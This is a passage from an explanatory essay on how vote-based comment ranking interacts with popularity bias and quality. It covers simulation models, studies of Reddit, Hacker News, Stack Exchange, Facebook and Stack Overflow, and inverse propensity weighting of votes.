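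Most comments get their votes within hours or days, whereas a film or a brand of coffee stays on sale for years and a recommender can learn about it from thousands of purchases. A model retrained monthly would rarely rank the same comment before and after learning from its votes, so those votes would affect later rankings almost entirely through what the model learned about the author, topic or style. Yahoo's hourly retraining was fast enough to learn from a comment while people were still reading it, but few comments would stay near the top through many rounds of retraining.

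Several of the recommenders in the Amazon and Last.fm simulations learn about each item only from the people who chose it, so they would have no basis for ranking a new comment. People also buy coffee every month and play the same artist every day, but they can upvote a comment only once. The 33% increase in concentration behind the rise from 0.71 to 0.95 therefore has no direct equivalent in a comment thread. The simulation by Chaney and colleagues is closer to a thread because it adds new items at every step and lets each person choose an item only once. However, people in the simulation choose from the whole catalogue, while readers of a thread choose from the comments under one post.

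The results may apply better to commenters than to comments, since a commenter, like a musician on Last.fm, can build a following over years. De Pasquale and colleagues describe such a pattern among creators in general, in which early engagement brings more promotion and newcomers find it harder to gain attention.

The problem with the labels carries over most directly to comments, because it doesn't depend on how long an item lasts and can arise even in a thread that lasts only an afternoon. None of these simulations used votes on comments, so it is uncertain how much the problem distorts the order of real ones. That depends on how often each kind of comment has appeared at the top.

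## When popular items are also good ones

Sorting by votes can help readers find good comments. Few people will read 500 comments, but those who have read some can point later readers to the best. In the example of comments A and B, 10% of readers upvote A and 30% upvote B. If 20 people read each comment, B gets more votes than A 93% of the time, so a reader who follows the votes will usually find the better comment without reading both.

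Ranking by predicted votes favors good items as long as position bias and social influence don't distort the votes. *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (2021) distinguishes popularity that comes from an item's quality, which is benign, from popularity that comes from people following the group against their own preferences, which is harmful. Whether ranking by popularity helps depends on how much each source contributes.

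### What counts as quality

Most research on this question defines quality as the popularity an item would have under fair conditions. Music Lab measured this directly, using its independent group. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (Stoddard, 2015) estimated it for links on Reddit and Hacker News, as the score each link would have received if every link had been shown, without scores, to the same number of randomly chosen users.

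Theorists can assign a quality to each item. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues, 2018), quality is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how often people choose an item when they don't know how popular it is. The model in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) requires only the ranking that users would agree on if they all chose independently.

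By any of these standards, the crowd is right by definition as long as nothing distorts its choices. If readers of the beetle thread prefer the joke to the correction, the joke counts as the better comment, even for someone who wants to know the beetle's name.

The crowd's judgment can differ from an outside standard. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) asked questions with correct answers, such as the number of dots in a picture. They scored each answer by its distance from the average guess, and found similar results when they used its distance from the correct answer. In *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) compared votes on Stack Exchange with a language model's ratings of the same answers.

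### Mixing popularity with judgment

Ciampaglia and colleagues simulated 1,000 items, which could be songs, videos or links, and drew their qualities at random. All items start equally popular. At each step someone selects one item, which adds one to its popularity. With probability *β*, the choice depends only on popularity. The program ranks the items by how often people have selected them, and the chance of selecting the item at rank *r* is

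$$
P(r) = \frac{r^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}}
$$

Otherwise, an item's chance of winning is proportional to its quality, so an item of quality 0.8 is twice as likely to win as one of quality 0.4.

*β* is the share of choices that follow popularity, and *α* is how strongly those choices favor top-ranked items. At *α* = 0, rank makes no difference. At *α* = 1, people who follow popularity choose the first item ten times as often as the tenth, and at *α* = 2 a hundred times as often. Once all 1,000 items have different ranks, the top item gets 13% of these choices at *α* = 1 and 61% at *α* = 2.

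The researchers measured two outcomes. Average quality is the mean quality of the items people selected, counting each item once per selection. Faithfulness is how closely the order by popularity matches the order by quality, measured by Kendall's *τ*. This is the share of item pairs that are in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Four items form six pairs, so one reversed pair gives 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0.

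If nobody follows popularity (*β* = 0), people select better items more often, and the average quality is

$$
\bar q = \frac{\int_0^1 q \cdot q \, dq}{\int_0^1 q \, dq} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}
$$

After enough selections, the popularity order also matches the quality order, so *τ* is 1. If everyone follows popularity (*β* = 1), quality never affects a choice, so the average quality is 1/2 and *τ* is 0.

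A mixture can do better than either alone. Average quality was highest when *α* was about 1 and *β* was about 0.3. In an earlier version with the same title, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) found that the best *β* was about 0.4, using runs of a million selections instead of 100 million.

Following popularity can help because individual judgments in this model are weak. Someone who judges by quality picks a perfect item only twice as often as an average one. The ranking pools thousands of these judgments, and people who follow it can concentrate on the items that did best. If the popularity order were perfect, their choices would have an average quality of 0.87 at *α* = 1. At *α* = 0.5 the average would be 0.66, no better than judging by quality, because the choices are spread too thinly over the list. This fits the simulations. When *α* was small, following popularity only lowered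 average quality.

If the order were perfect, *α* = 2 would give an even higher average, above 0.99. But it concentrates selections so heavily at the top that the order can't become perfect. At *β* = 0.3, the top item gets 18% of all selections because of its rank, and the second item gets 5%. Even an item of perfect quality gets only about 0.14% because of its quality. The first item therefore extends its lead over the second, however low its own quality, and luck plays a large part in deciding which item takes first place early on.

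The first few places also lock in at *α* = 1, but mistakes there do less harm because the top five items get only 9% of all selections through their rank, compared with 27% at *α* = 2.

Such mistakes barely lower faithfulness. If five random items held the top five places and the other 995 were in perfect order, *τ* would still be about 0.99. A site could therefore report an excellent match between popularity and quality even though more than a quarter of its users' choices went to five random items.

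Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that a platform could estimate *α* from how engagement falls with position, then adjust *β* to get the best average quality. However, a forum would have difficulty reproducing their best case. When people in the model judge by quality, they choose from all 1,000 items, and an item in last place is as visible as one in first. At *β* = 0.3, people make 70% of their choices this way. A forum would have to show most of its readers comments from all over the thread. The published simulations also ran for an average of 100,000 selections per item, far more than the number of votes almost any comment gets.

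### Picking the best of a few

In the model of Gaeta and colleagues, each user inspects *K* different items and selects the best. An item's chance of being among the *K* depends on its popularity rank, again in proportion to rank^(−*α*). The researchers asked how large *K* must be, at minimum, to guarantee that the popularity ranking eventually has every item in the right order, whatever happened early on. They call this value *K*ₘᵢₙ.

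If *K* is 1, users compare nothing, so quality has no effect. If *α* is 0, comparing two items at a time is enough for the vote totals to eventually match the order of quality. For example, four items form six pairs, which are equally likely to appear because popularity doesn't affect which pairs people see. The best item wins three of these pairs, the second-best wins two, the third-best wins one and the worst wins none.

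When users focus only mildly on popular items, inspecting two items each is no longer enough. Suppose there are 100 items, *α* is 0.5, and the second-best item is in first place, with the best item just behind it. Users choose the best item whenever they inspect it. But they inspect the leader more often, and they usually choose it because they are comparing it with one of the 98 weaker items. The second-best item gets 10.1% of selections and the best gets 7.5%, so the wrong order lasts. Each user would have to inspect nine items to guarantee that the best one ends up first.

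For any *α* above 0 and up to 1, *K*ₘᵢₙ grows without limit as the number of items increases. Gaeta and colleagues call this range the harmful regime. In simulations where *K* was too small, wrong orders appeared about as often as the right one, even when all items started level.

Above *α* = 1, in the benign regime, *K*ₘᵢₙ stays small however many items there are. People mostly inspect the first few places, so the best and second-best items often compete directly and the best one wins. For 100 items and *α* = 2, the researchers' approximate formula gives a *K*ₘᵢₙ of 3. The drawback is that once the order is right, the best item gets more than 90% of all selections. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) similarly shows that the best product ends up with a monopoly in a market that ranks products by their true quality.

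When a factual question has one right answer, it may be fine for one comment to get nearly all the votes. For jokes or opinions, a site may prefer to spread votes across more comments, even if that means a few ranking mistakes.

The guarantee also depends on everyone comparing items. If at least half of users simply take the most popular item, no value of *K* is large enough, because the leader gets at least half of all selections whatever its quality. A much smaller share can also do harm. With 100 items, *α* = 0 and two items inspected, users who compare items choose the best one only 2% of the time. If 2% of users always take the leader, even the worst item can stay in first place once it gets there.

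Gaeta and colleagues also tried two and three groups of users who ranked the same ten items differently. Average quality tended to fall as they added groups, since no single order could suit people who disagreed.

### Why the two models seem to disagree

Ciampaglia and colleagues found the best results near *α* = 1 and lock-in above it, while Gaeta and colleagues place the danger between 0 and 1 and safety above 1. One reason is that *α* controls different things in the two models. In Ciampaglia and colleagues' model, people who follow popularity take an item without judging it, so raising *α* sends more selections to the leading item. These people behave much like the users in Gaeta and colleagues' model who always take the most popular item. In that model, *α* determines only what people inspect, so raising it makes the strongest items compete with each other.

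The models give the same result when popularity plays no part. If qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, picking the better of two random items gives each item the same chance of being chosen as picking in proportion to quality. The chosen item's average quality is 2/3 in both cases.

The papers also define success differently. With 100 items and *K* = 2, a site passes the test of Gaeta and colleagues at *α* = 0 but fails it at *α* = 0.5. But if items are scored from 1 (worst) to 100 (best), the average selection scores 67 at *α* = 0 and about 82 at *α* = 0.5. Users choose better items on average in the harmful regime, even though the best item may not be on top.

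Some ranking failures do more harm than others. For ten items with *α* = 1 and *K* = 2, Gaeta and colleagues found four orders that could last. One was correct, and the other three rearranged only the best three items. A reader who sees the second-best comment first loses little. People who choose the top item without looking at any others do much more damage, because they can keep a bad item on top.

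### Measuring how often people follow the leader

To estimate how common such behaviour is, Burghardt and colleagues had about 1,800 people on Mechanical Turk guess quantities, such as the number of dots in a picture or the ratio of two areas. A third of the participants wrote down their own guesses. The rest chose between two answers shown in random order. They picked the upper answer 52% of the time when it had no label and 59% of the time when it was labelled as the more popular one.

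The choices fitted a simple model in which some people choose at random. Of the others, a share *p* take the upper answer whatever it is, and the rest take the answer closer to their own guess. The estimated *p* was 5% without the label and 21% with it.

This gives a threshold for when votes can correct a wrong order. Let *s* be the share of people who prefer the better answer when they judge on merit. If that answer is in the lower place, it gains on its rival only if it gets more than half of the votes there, which requires

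$$
(1-p)\,s > \tfrac{1}{2}
$$

People who choose at random split evenly, so they don't affect the threshold. With *p* at 20%, *s* must exceed 62.5%. If only 60% prefer the better answer, it gets 68% of the non-random votes when it is in the upper place but 48% when it is in the lower one, so either answer can stay ahead. In simulations with small differences in quality, the worse answer was often still first after 20,000 votes.

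Popularity therefore reliably separates very good items from very bad ones, but not items of similar quality. Burghardt and colleagues point out that this matches Music Lab, where songs of middling quality had the least predictable success.

More votes don't necessarily bring the best items to the top. Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, prove for a broad class of models that if higher-ranked items tend to gain popularity faster, the order eventually stops changing, and more than one final order may be possible. Lasting success doesn't prove that an item is good, either. In a simulation from *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026), people reacted to posts at random. When the site ranked by popularity, a post's early reactions still predicted its later visibility almost perfectly, with a correlation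 of 0.98.

Popularity can reflect both independent preferences and early luck. *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents chose scientific papers. Seeing other agents' choices concentrated their attention but mostly preserved the ranking they produced independently. Early luck also persisted. A lead of ten percentage points in the first choices was associated with a later lead of about three points, compared with 0.2 points among agents who chose independently.

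### Reddit and Hacker News in 2014

From May 26 to June 6, 2014, Stoddard recorded the positions and votes of links on Hacker News and in several large Reddit communities every ten minutes. To separate quality from position, Stoddard used Poisson regression, a method for analysing counts. The expected number of votes on link *i* in ten minutes is

$$
\mathbb{E}[\text{votes}] = \exp\big(p_j + q_i + a \cdot \text{age} + b \ln(\text{score})\big)
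$$

Here *pⱼ* is the effect of being in position *j*, *qᵢ* reflects the link's quality, and the last two terms account for its age and displayed score. Because of the exponential, each term multiplies the expected votes by a factor. Suppose tenth place generally brings four times as many votes as fortieth. A link that gets eight votes in tenth place and one that gets two in fortieth then have the same estimated quality, if their ages and scores are equal. Links change position, so the regression can compare each link with itself in different positions and with other links in the same position. For Reddit, Stoddard also adjusted for the balance of upvotes and downvotes.

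Stoddard checked the method on data from Music Lab. It accurately predicted the songs' relative success among people who did not see download counts, using only data from the worlds in which people did. On Reddit and Hacker News, it explained between 52% and 65% of the variation in votes that Stoddard had kept out of the estimation.

The table shows the Spearman correlation of the links' quality with their final scores and with their estimated views. The correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

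| Site or community | Quality and final score | Quality and estimated views |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| r/videos | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| r/pics | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| r/news | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Music Lab | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Few mediocre links became very popular, and few of the best links ended with low scores. Stoddard concludes that popularity reflected quality better than Music Lab had led researchers to expect, although the two news communities were close to Music Lab's figure. On Hacker News, where users could not downvote links, weaker links got a larger share of views than on Reddit, but those views led to few votes.

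The study's main limitation is that it covers only links that people had a chance to see. Only 1,500 of the about 5,000 links submitted to Hacker News in that period reached the main ranking. A link that disappears quickly leaves too few observations to estimate its quality. The median link in the data had 21 votes on Hacker News and 38 on Reddit.

Stoddard's own data show how much luck matters when a link enters the main ranking on Hacker News. Some links entered it with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. Whether they started on the first or second page depended on which other links were competing at the time. Those that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second.

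A popular link is probably good, but an unpopular one may be good too, as Gilbert's overlooked links suggest. Stoddard makes the same point about "Gangnam Style", the most watched YouTube video of 2012. It would probably beat most other widely watched videos in a fair vote, but a nearly unknown video might well beat it.

The correlations may also be too high, because Stoddard estimated each link's quality from the same votes that make up its final score. If a newsletter sends a crowd of readers to a link, the extra votes raise both its score and its estimated quality. In r/news and r/pics, the full model implied that more people saw positions 200 to 300 than the top 50, so Stoddard dropped the displayed score from the model for those two communities. Their quality estimates may therefore include some social influence. The data also leave out the first few positions in each Reddit community,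 where position bias is likely to be strongest, because links there could collect votes from Reddit's general front page.

Links have a second chance that comments lack. Stoddard studied videos that became popular on Reddit in 2012. Of those with more than a million YouTube views, 59% succeeded on their first submission, compared with 76% of those with fewer views. The rest succeeded because someone posted them again. Nobody is likely to repost the entomologist's correction, and a copy would start even further behind the joke.

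### Votes on answers

Answers on Stack Exchange are closer to comments, since they compete under a single question, but the evidence there is less encouraging. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) compared data from the site with an experiment that listed answers in an arbitrary order. People's preference for the upper answers was very similar in both. If the site's votes had put much better answers on top, those answers should have had a larger advantage than the top answers in the experiment. The paper concludes that position, rather than quality, is a major reason answers become popular.

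Liu and colleagues compared the ranking of answers by votes with two outside measures, the tone of the comments under each answer and a helpfulness rating by OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the eight communities for which they give details, Kendall's *τ* was between 0.03 and 0.17 for tone and between 0.06 and 0.18 for helpfulness. A *τ* of 0.1 means the two rankings put about 55% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

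They then estimated what the votes would have been if position and earlier votes had made no difference. Agreement with GPT-4o improved in seven of the eight communities and in 81% of the 120 they studied, so distorted votes were part of the problem. But even after the adjustment, *τ* was only 0.15 to 0.26 in the eight communities, so most of the disagreement remained.

This doesn't contradict Stoddard's much higher figures, because Stoddard compared votes with an estimate of fairer votes, while Liu and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o's judgments. Voters' tastes may differ from GPT-4o's. Voters may also be better judges, particularly on MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, where an answer can look helpful but contain an error that only a specialist would notice. GPT-4o's judgments also aren't fully independent of the site's users, since Liu and colleagues gave the model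 the comments on each answer along with the answer. They did not compare GPT-4o with human evaluators, which they leave to future work.

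## What ranking does to later votes, comments and commenters

Most studies so far have taken the comments as given and measured which ones get votes. But ranking can also affect what people write next and who comes back to comment. Suppose the beetle forum changes its ranker, and over the next few months identifications rise from 40% to 60% of upvoted comments. Readers may simply be seeing more of the identifications people were already posting. The regulars may have started writing identifications instead of jokes because they now see identifications at the top. Or the people who posted jokes may have left while more entomologists joined.

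The votes look the same whether the ranker has changed what readers see, what commenters write or who comments, but the effect of going back to the old ranker would differ. If only what readers see has changed, the old mix would return at once. If the comments being written or the people writing them have changed, the old ranker would have fewer jokes to choose from.

### The same articles in a different order

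Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, studied the effect of exposure alone in Reddit's largest politics community, where people post news articles and discuss them. The first step was to measure what a higher position does for a post. In their audit of r/popular, Chan and colleagues could not rule out that a burst of upvotes had both lifted a post and brought it comments. Moehring could get closer to cause and effect, because Reddit published its code until 2017, including its default formula for ordering posts:

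$$
s = \text{sign}(u)\,\log_{10}\max(|u|,1) - \frac{a}{45{,}000}
$$

Here *u* is upvotes minus downvotes and *a* is the post's age in seconds. A post with 100 net votes scores the same as one with 10 that is 12.5 hours younger. When two posts have nearly equal scores, a few votes or minutes decide which ranks higher, so the two should be about equally good.

Moving from second place to first raised a post's comments over the next 20 minutes by about 44%, with a margin of error from roughly 10% to 90%. Moving from third to second raised them by about 27%, and the gains were mostly smaller further down. Simply comparing posts in the first two places would have given about 144% instead of 44%, because posts at the top also tend to be the ones people want to discuss.

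Moehring then adapted the examination model from votes to comments. Once someone has seen an article, their chance of commenting on it depends on the article's general appeal and on their taste for publishers of a given political slant and credibility. Moehring fitted the model to about 8,300 very active users and simulated what they would have done if Reddit had ordered the same 25 posts differently. Moehring measured quality by the publisher's credibility, as rated by professional organisations.

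| How the site orders the 25 posts | Articles people comment on, compared with Reddit's order | Average share from high-credibility publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's formula | – | 79.0% |
| By expected comments, same order for everyone | +20.8% | 79.9% |
| By expected comments, separately for each user | +22.8% | 79.0% |
| By expected comments on credible publishers, separately for each user | +16.6% | 90.0% |

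Personalization barely changed the average credibility, but it widened the gap between users. People who already favoured credible publishers mostly got slightly more of them. The share of credible publishers fell for 41% of users, in some cases by more than ten percentage points, and it fell most for those who had commented most on less credible publishers. About 71% of users also commented on a politically narrower range of publishers. The tone of the comments hardly changed, with the share that were negative rising by 0.2 percentage points from 51.2%.

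Nobody saw these rankings. The model keeps everyone's tastes fixed and adds no new users, so it covers only the first of the three ways the mix can shift. It also treats each decision to comment as independent. But someone who spends ten minutes arguing under one article may have no time for the next, and comments would then rise by less than 22.8%.

### Facebook's test of comment order

Berry and Taylor (2017), in *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square*, report an experiment that Facebook ran on large public Pages from June 27 to August 1, 2016. It compared showing the most recent comments under a post first with ranking them by "social feedback", which favoured comments that other viewers had responded well to, for example by liking them.

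For each pair of viewer and post, Facebook set the default comment order at random to either recency or social feedback. One person could therefore see different orders on different posts, and two people could see the same comments in different orders. Viewers could switch to the other order from a menu. The test covered 45.4 million pairs, with 25.9 million viewers and 6.7 million posts.

To measure quality, the researchers asked 23 professional raters to score 100,000 comments from 1 to 5 by how much each added to the conversation. They trained a model on these ratings to predict from a comment's text whether it would score at least 3, which they called high quality. Given one high-quality comment and one that fell short, the model scored the high-quality one higher 90% of the time. The threshold was fairly low, since an original question or opinion was enough for a 3. The model also couldn't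 check facts, so in the beetle thread it might well have rated both the correction and the mistaken identification high quality.

With social feedback, the average predicted quality of the top comments people saw rose from 0.2 to 0.45. Viewers gave more likes but did not write significantly more comments. The comments they wrote were 50% more likely to be high quality.

Part of these gains probably comes from Facebook users' habit of writing comments that consist only of a friend's name, to alert the friend to a post. Few others like these comments, so ranking by social feedback moves them down, while ordering by recency leaves them on top until newer ones arrive. Berry and Taylor give this as a reason why viewed quality rose so much. It could also help explain the better writing, because someone who sees a column of names may be more likely to add another. The researchers don't report results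 without these comments, so it is unclear how much of the 50% came from better contributions to the discussion and how much from less tagging.

### The same writers, writing better

A rise in average quality could mean that good writers commented more or that the same writers wrote better comments. Suppose careful writers and casual writers each post half of all comments, and 60% of the careful writers' comments are good, compared with 20% of the casual writers'. Overall, 40% of comments are good. That figure rises to 50% if careful writers start posting three quarters of the comments. It also rises to 50% if nobody changes how often they comment but the percentage of good comments goes up by ten points in each group.

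To tell these apart, Berry and Taylor looked at people who had written at least ten comments on public Pages in the two weeks before the test, and grouped them by the average quality of those comments. Social feedback improved the quality of comments in every group and had little effect on how many comments each group wrote. Most of the gain therefore came from the same people writing better comments. This analysis leaves out occasional commenters, who may be easier to encourage or discourage.

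Berry and Taylor explain the improvement by social norms. People who see litter on the ground conclude that littering is normal there, and people who see thoughtful comments may conclude that thoughtful comments are expected. On average, commenters' wording became 5% less similar to what they had read, which suggests that they weren't replying to it more directly. But similarity rose among the quarter of commenters with the best earlier comments and fell among the quarter with the worst. The best writers may have been engaging with the comments they saw, while the others may have followed the standard those comments set without discussing the same subject.

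The gap in likes and viewed quality between the two orders grew with the number of comments in a discussion. Above 1,000 comments, however, quality under social feedback levelled off. Berry and Taylor suggest that a few comments had by then collected so many likes that good new ones could no longer reach the top, which would be a counting loop. Quality could also have stopped rising because posts that draw this many comments attract a larger but weaker pool of them. Under the recency order, quality was lower in these largest discussions than in those with 301 to 1,000 comments, which suggests that many people were adding poor comments.

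### What the Facebook test held constant

Each pair of a viewer and a post had only a small chance of being in the test, and comments from both groups went into the same pool, so people in the recency group could see excellent comments written by people in the social feedback group. Berry and Taylor chose this design because, if Facebook had assigned whole posts to one order or the other, the two sets of posts would have gathered different comments. They could not then have separated the effect of ordering a given pool from the effect of having a better pool to order.

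The test measured only one pass through the loop. Suppose that 20% of the comments people write are good when the top comments have a quality of 0.2, and 30% are good when it is 0.45. Each 0.01 rise in the quality of the top comments then adds 0.4 percentage points to the share of good comments people write. If a Page gave everyone the better order, and each point gained in that share raised the quality of what readers saw by 0.01, the first ten-point gain would lead to another 4 points, then 1.6, and so on, for a total of almost 17. These figures are invented apart from the rise from 0.2 to 0.45 and the 50% improvement in what people write. The loop could also make comments worse. If early favourites held the top places, people who write good comments later might stop writing them.

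### What votes do to the people who receive them

Commenters also respond to the votes on their own comments. *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied this with 42 million comments and 140 million votes from the news sites CNN, Breitbart, IGN and Allkpop. It paired commenters who had written comments of similar quality but received very different votes, and compared the next three comments from each. CNN alone provided 35,640 pairs.

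The researchers measured a comment's quality with a model trained to predict its share of upvotes from its words and word pairs. They could not use the votes themselves, because votes may reflect a community's opinion of the commenter. They also matched commenters on comment length, number of earlier comments and the votes on those comments.

Commenters wrote comments of lower predicted quality after a bad reception, but showed no consistent change after a good one. They posted about 15% less often after receiving no votes, 20% more often after a good reception and 30% more often after a bad one. Badly received commenters also downvoted other people more in the following week. A bad reception therefore seems to bring a community more comments from the people it had tried to discourage.

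A comment counted as "bad" if its share of upvotes was in the bottom quarter for its site, among comments with at least ten votes. On Breitbart, where nearly all votes were upvotes, a comment with 24 upvotes and one downvote fell in that quarter. Such mild disapproval seems unlikely to make people write worse.

The drop may partly come from the matching. Before matching, the well-received comments had an average predicted quality of 0.885 on CNN and the badly received ones 0.810. To form pairs of equal quality, Cheng and colleagues had to use comments averaging 0.828, which is above the average for the badly received group. If the people who wrote those badly received comments had happened to write a better one than usual, their next comments would tend to be worse whatever the votes. Matching on past votes reduces this problem but may not remove it, because the text model explained only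 a quarter of the variation in human ratings of 171 comments.

These results may differ from Facebook's, where writing improved, because the two studies changed different things. People on Facebook saw better examples before they wrote, while people on the news sites received votes on what they had already written, and authors can't learn from a vote count what to do differently. Ranking determines both which examples people see and which authors get read, and therefore who gets votes. Authors at the bottom of the page are the most likely to get none, and in the news communities, authors who got no votes went on to write less often.

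### One random upvote on Stack Overflow

Because Cheng and colleagues did not control the votes, people who received them may have differed from those who didn't. Wachs and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning upvotes at random. From June to October 2022, they gave new questions on Stack Overflow zero, one or two upvotes from accounts that looked ordinary. The final sample had 22,856 people, with one question each.

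| Over the next four weeks | No planted upvote | One or two | Relative change | Relative change after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked another question | 27.1% | 28.8% | +6.3% | +1.1%, not significant |
| Answered someone else's question | 16.3% | 18.4% | +12.9% | +6.4% |

A second upvote brought no detectable gain, but the experiment had at most a 30% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one observed. First-time posters responded about as much as experienced users.

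An upvote on Stack Overflow encourages the person who asked, and it also moves the question up, so more people see and answer it. Wachs and colleagues estimated how much of an upvote's effect on asking again came from this added visibility, using the 18,564 people whose questions had no answer when the experiment began. A planted upvote raised the chance of getting an answer by 7.9 percentage points. Among people without a planted upvote, those who got an answer were 6.8 points more likely to ask again. If the answer caused that whole difference, added visibility would account for 0.079 × 6.8, or about 0.5 points. The upvote's total effect on asking again in this group was 2.7 points, so visibility explains at most about 20% of it.

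The same calculation gives about 65% for answering other people's questions, with an interval from 31% to 98%. People who got an answer were 18.7 points more likely to go on to answer someone else. The 65% and the 18.7 points are both upper limits, because people whose questions get answered probably differ in other ways from those whose questions don't. Among people who got no answer, those whose questions had many views were no more likely to take part again than those whose questions had few, so extra views mattered only if they brought an answer.

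The overall result is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers aimed for 33,600 people but lost about a third, mainly because users deleted their questions, and they lost more from the group without upvotes. Under the worst assumptions about the missing people, the overall effects of one or two upvotes on asking and on answering could each be slightly below zero. The effect on doing at least one of the two stays positive, and so do all the effects of a single upvote.

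The planted upvotes on Stack Overflow did not detectably attract further votes, whereas a planted upvote on a comment raised final ratings by 25% on the news site that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied. The scarcity of votes on Stack Overflow may explain the difference. Questions without a planted upvote gained only 0.07 net votes on average in four weeks, so the experiment could barely have detected a 25% rise. The counting loop may work only with more voters than a typical question gets, though a single vote is enough to affect the person who receives it.

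Wachs and colleagues did not measure the quality of what people wrote afterward, but they cite an experiment by Burtch and colleagues on Reddit's Gold awards, which users bought for one another. Recipients posted more, and their new posts resembled the ones that had won the award. If ordinary upvotes have the same effect, a forum that keeps jokes on top would get more jokes from the people who write them. The next model would then be trained on data in which jokes were both more common and more upvoted.

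### Who joins in

A new feed can bring in people who would not otherwise take part. In June 2018, Reddit added a News tab to its app for Apple devices, which showed everyone popular posts from selected news communities. *News Feeds and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2022) found that the tab increased the share of these devices on which people engaged with news, and that the added engagement was similar in quality to the rest. On Facebook, by contrast, reordering comments had little effect on who wrote them. Reordering can influence only people who have already reached the comments, while a new tab can show news to people who had never looked for it.

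People who vote can also differ from people who comment. Donati and Song (2026), in *Social Media Comments*, found this when they advertised posts by the racial justice organisation Color of Change to about 131,000 Facebook users. The table shows how many of the people reached left a one-tap reaction, such as a like, and how many commented.

| Group | Reacted | Commented |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.4% | 0.5% |
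| Men | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Strongly Democratic areas | about 10% | 0.8% |
| Strongly Republican areas | 7.5% | 1.3% |

Most reactions supported the posts, while most comments opposed them. A ranker that predicts likes would therefore learn from different people than one that predicts comments, and their outputs for the same post might be opposite. The percentages don't describe Facebook users in general, because Facebook showed these advertisements to people it expected to respond.

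Donati and Song then used the comments in an experiment. In March and April 2025, they showed posts about environmental justice to 1,054,015 other users. The comment section contained, at random, two supportive comments, two opposing ones, one of each, or none. A program hid new comments as they arrived, so later viewers saw only the assigned ones and no feedback loop could form.

Users had to click to see the comments. About 19% more of them opened the post when it had comments. The stance of the comments made no difference to this, as expected, because users couldn't know it before clicking. After users clicked, opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by 45% compared with no comments, and clicks on the link to the organisation's website by 15%. Supportive comments had no significant effect on either.

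The 45% increase is based on few people. Each group had about 264,000 people. About 50 reacted, commented or shared in the group that saw no comments, and about 75 did in the group that saw opposing ones. Link clicks rose by a smaller percentage, from about 600 to 690, but that estimate is based on more events.

About nine tenths of the added reactions, comments and shares supported the post. Supporters may have been responding to criticism, much as readers of the news site that Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied made up for planted downvotes. Donati and Song also suggest that opposing comments encouraged conservatives who agreed with those comments, because the effect was largest in Republican areas. This explanation fits less well with the supportive tone, but the researchers could not break down tone by area, so both explanations remain possible.

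To test whether the comments changed minds, Donati and Song ran a separate experiment with 3,868 participants recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research studies. Participants saw three posts with no comments, supportive comments or opposing comments, this time without having to click. Both kinds of comment kept people on the posts for about 40% longer. Opposing comments also moved attitudes away from the organisation's position by 0.13 standard deviations and cut the share of people willing to donate part of a possible lottery prize from 73% to about 67%. Supportive comments did not significantly change attitudes or willingness to donate.

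Opposing comments thus brought the organisation more support on Facebook and less in the survey. Both results can be right because they describe different people. Even with opposing comments, only about one Facebook user in 3,500 reacted, commented or shared, and most of those moved to do so agreed with the post. The survey recorded the views of everyone who took part, including people who would have scrolled past the post without responding. A ranker trained on Facebook's reactions would have no record of what those people thought.

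## Collecting votes that the ranking has not distorted

Votes can't show what people thought of a comment they never read. But a site can estimate how many people read each comment and adjust its vote count accordingly, or it can change what it shows so that people read more of the comments. In both approaches, the site still predicts votes but tries to make them better evidence of what readers like.

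### Weighting votes by exposure

In the example of comments A and B, 80% of viewers read the top slot and 20% read the one below. With the weaker comment A on top, 1,000 viewers give A 80 votes and B 60. Inverse propensity weighting divides each comment's votes by the probability that a viewer read it where it stood:

$$
\frac{80}{0.8} = 100 \qquad\qquad \frac{60}{0.2} = 300
$$

These are the votes that A and B would have received if all 1,000 viewers had read both, so the method recovers the true upvote rates of 10% and 30%. Each vote for B counts as five because one in five viewers read the lower slot.

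A training program can apply the same correction row by row. For each upvote from the lower slot, it counts five upvotes and removes four rows labelled "not upvoted", so the total still matches the number of impressions. B's 60 upvotes become 300, its 940 rows without an upvote fall to 700, and the model learns a rate of 30%.

The correction is right on average, but it magnifies random variation in the votes. Suppose comments with a true upvote rate of 30% appear in three different slots on a page with 1,000 viewers. The table shows the range that would contain about 70% of results.

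| Viewers who read the slot | Votes | Estimated upvote rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 227 to 253 | 28% to 32% |
| 20% | 52 to 68 | 26% to 34% |
| 2% | 4 to 8 | 20% to 40% |

Engineers can reduce this noise by capping the weights. With a cap of ten, the six votes expected in the least-read slot count as 60 instead of 300. The estimate then varies less, but it averages 6%, so a good comment near the bottom still looks worse than A.

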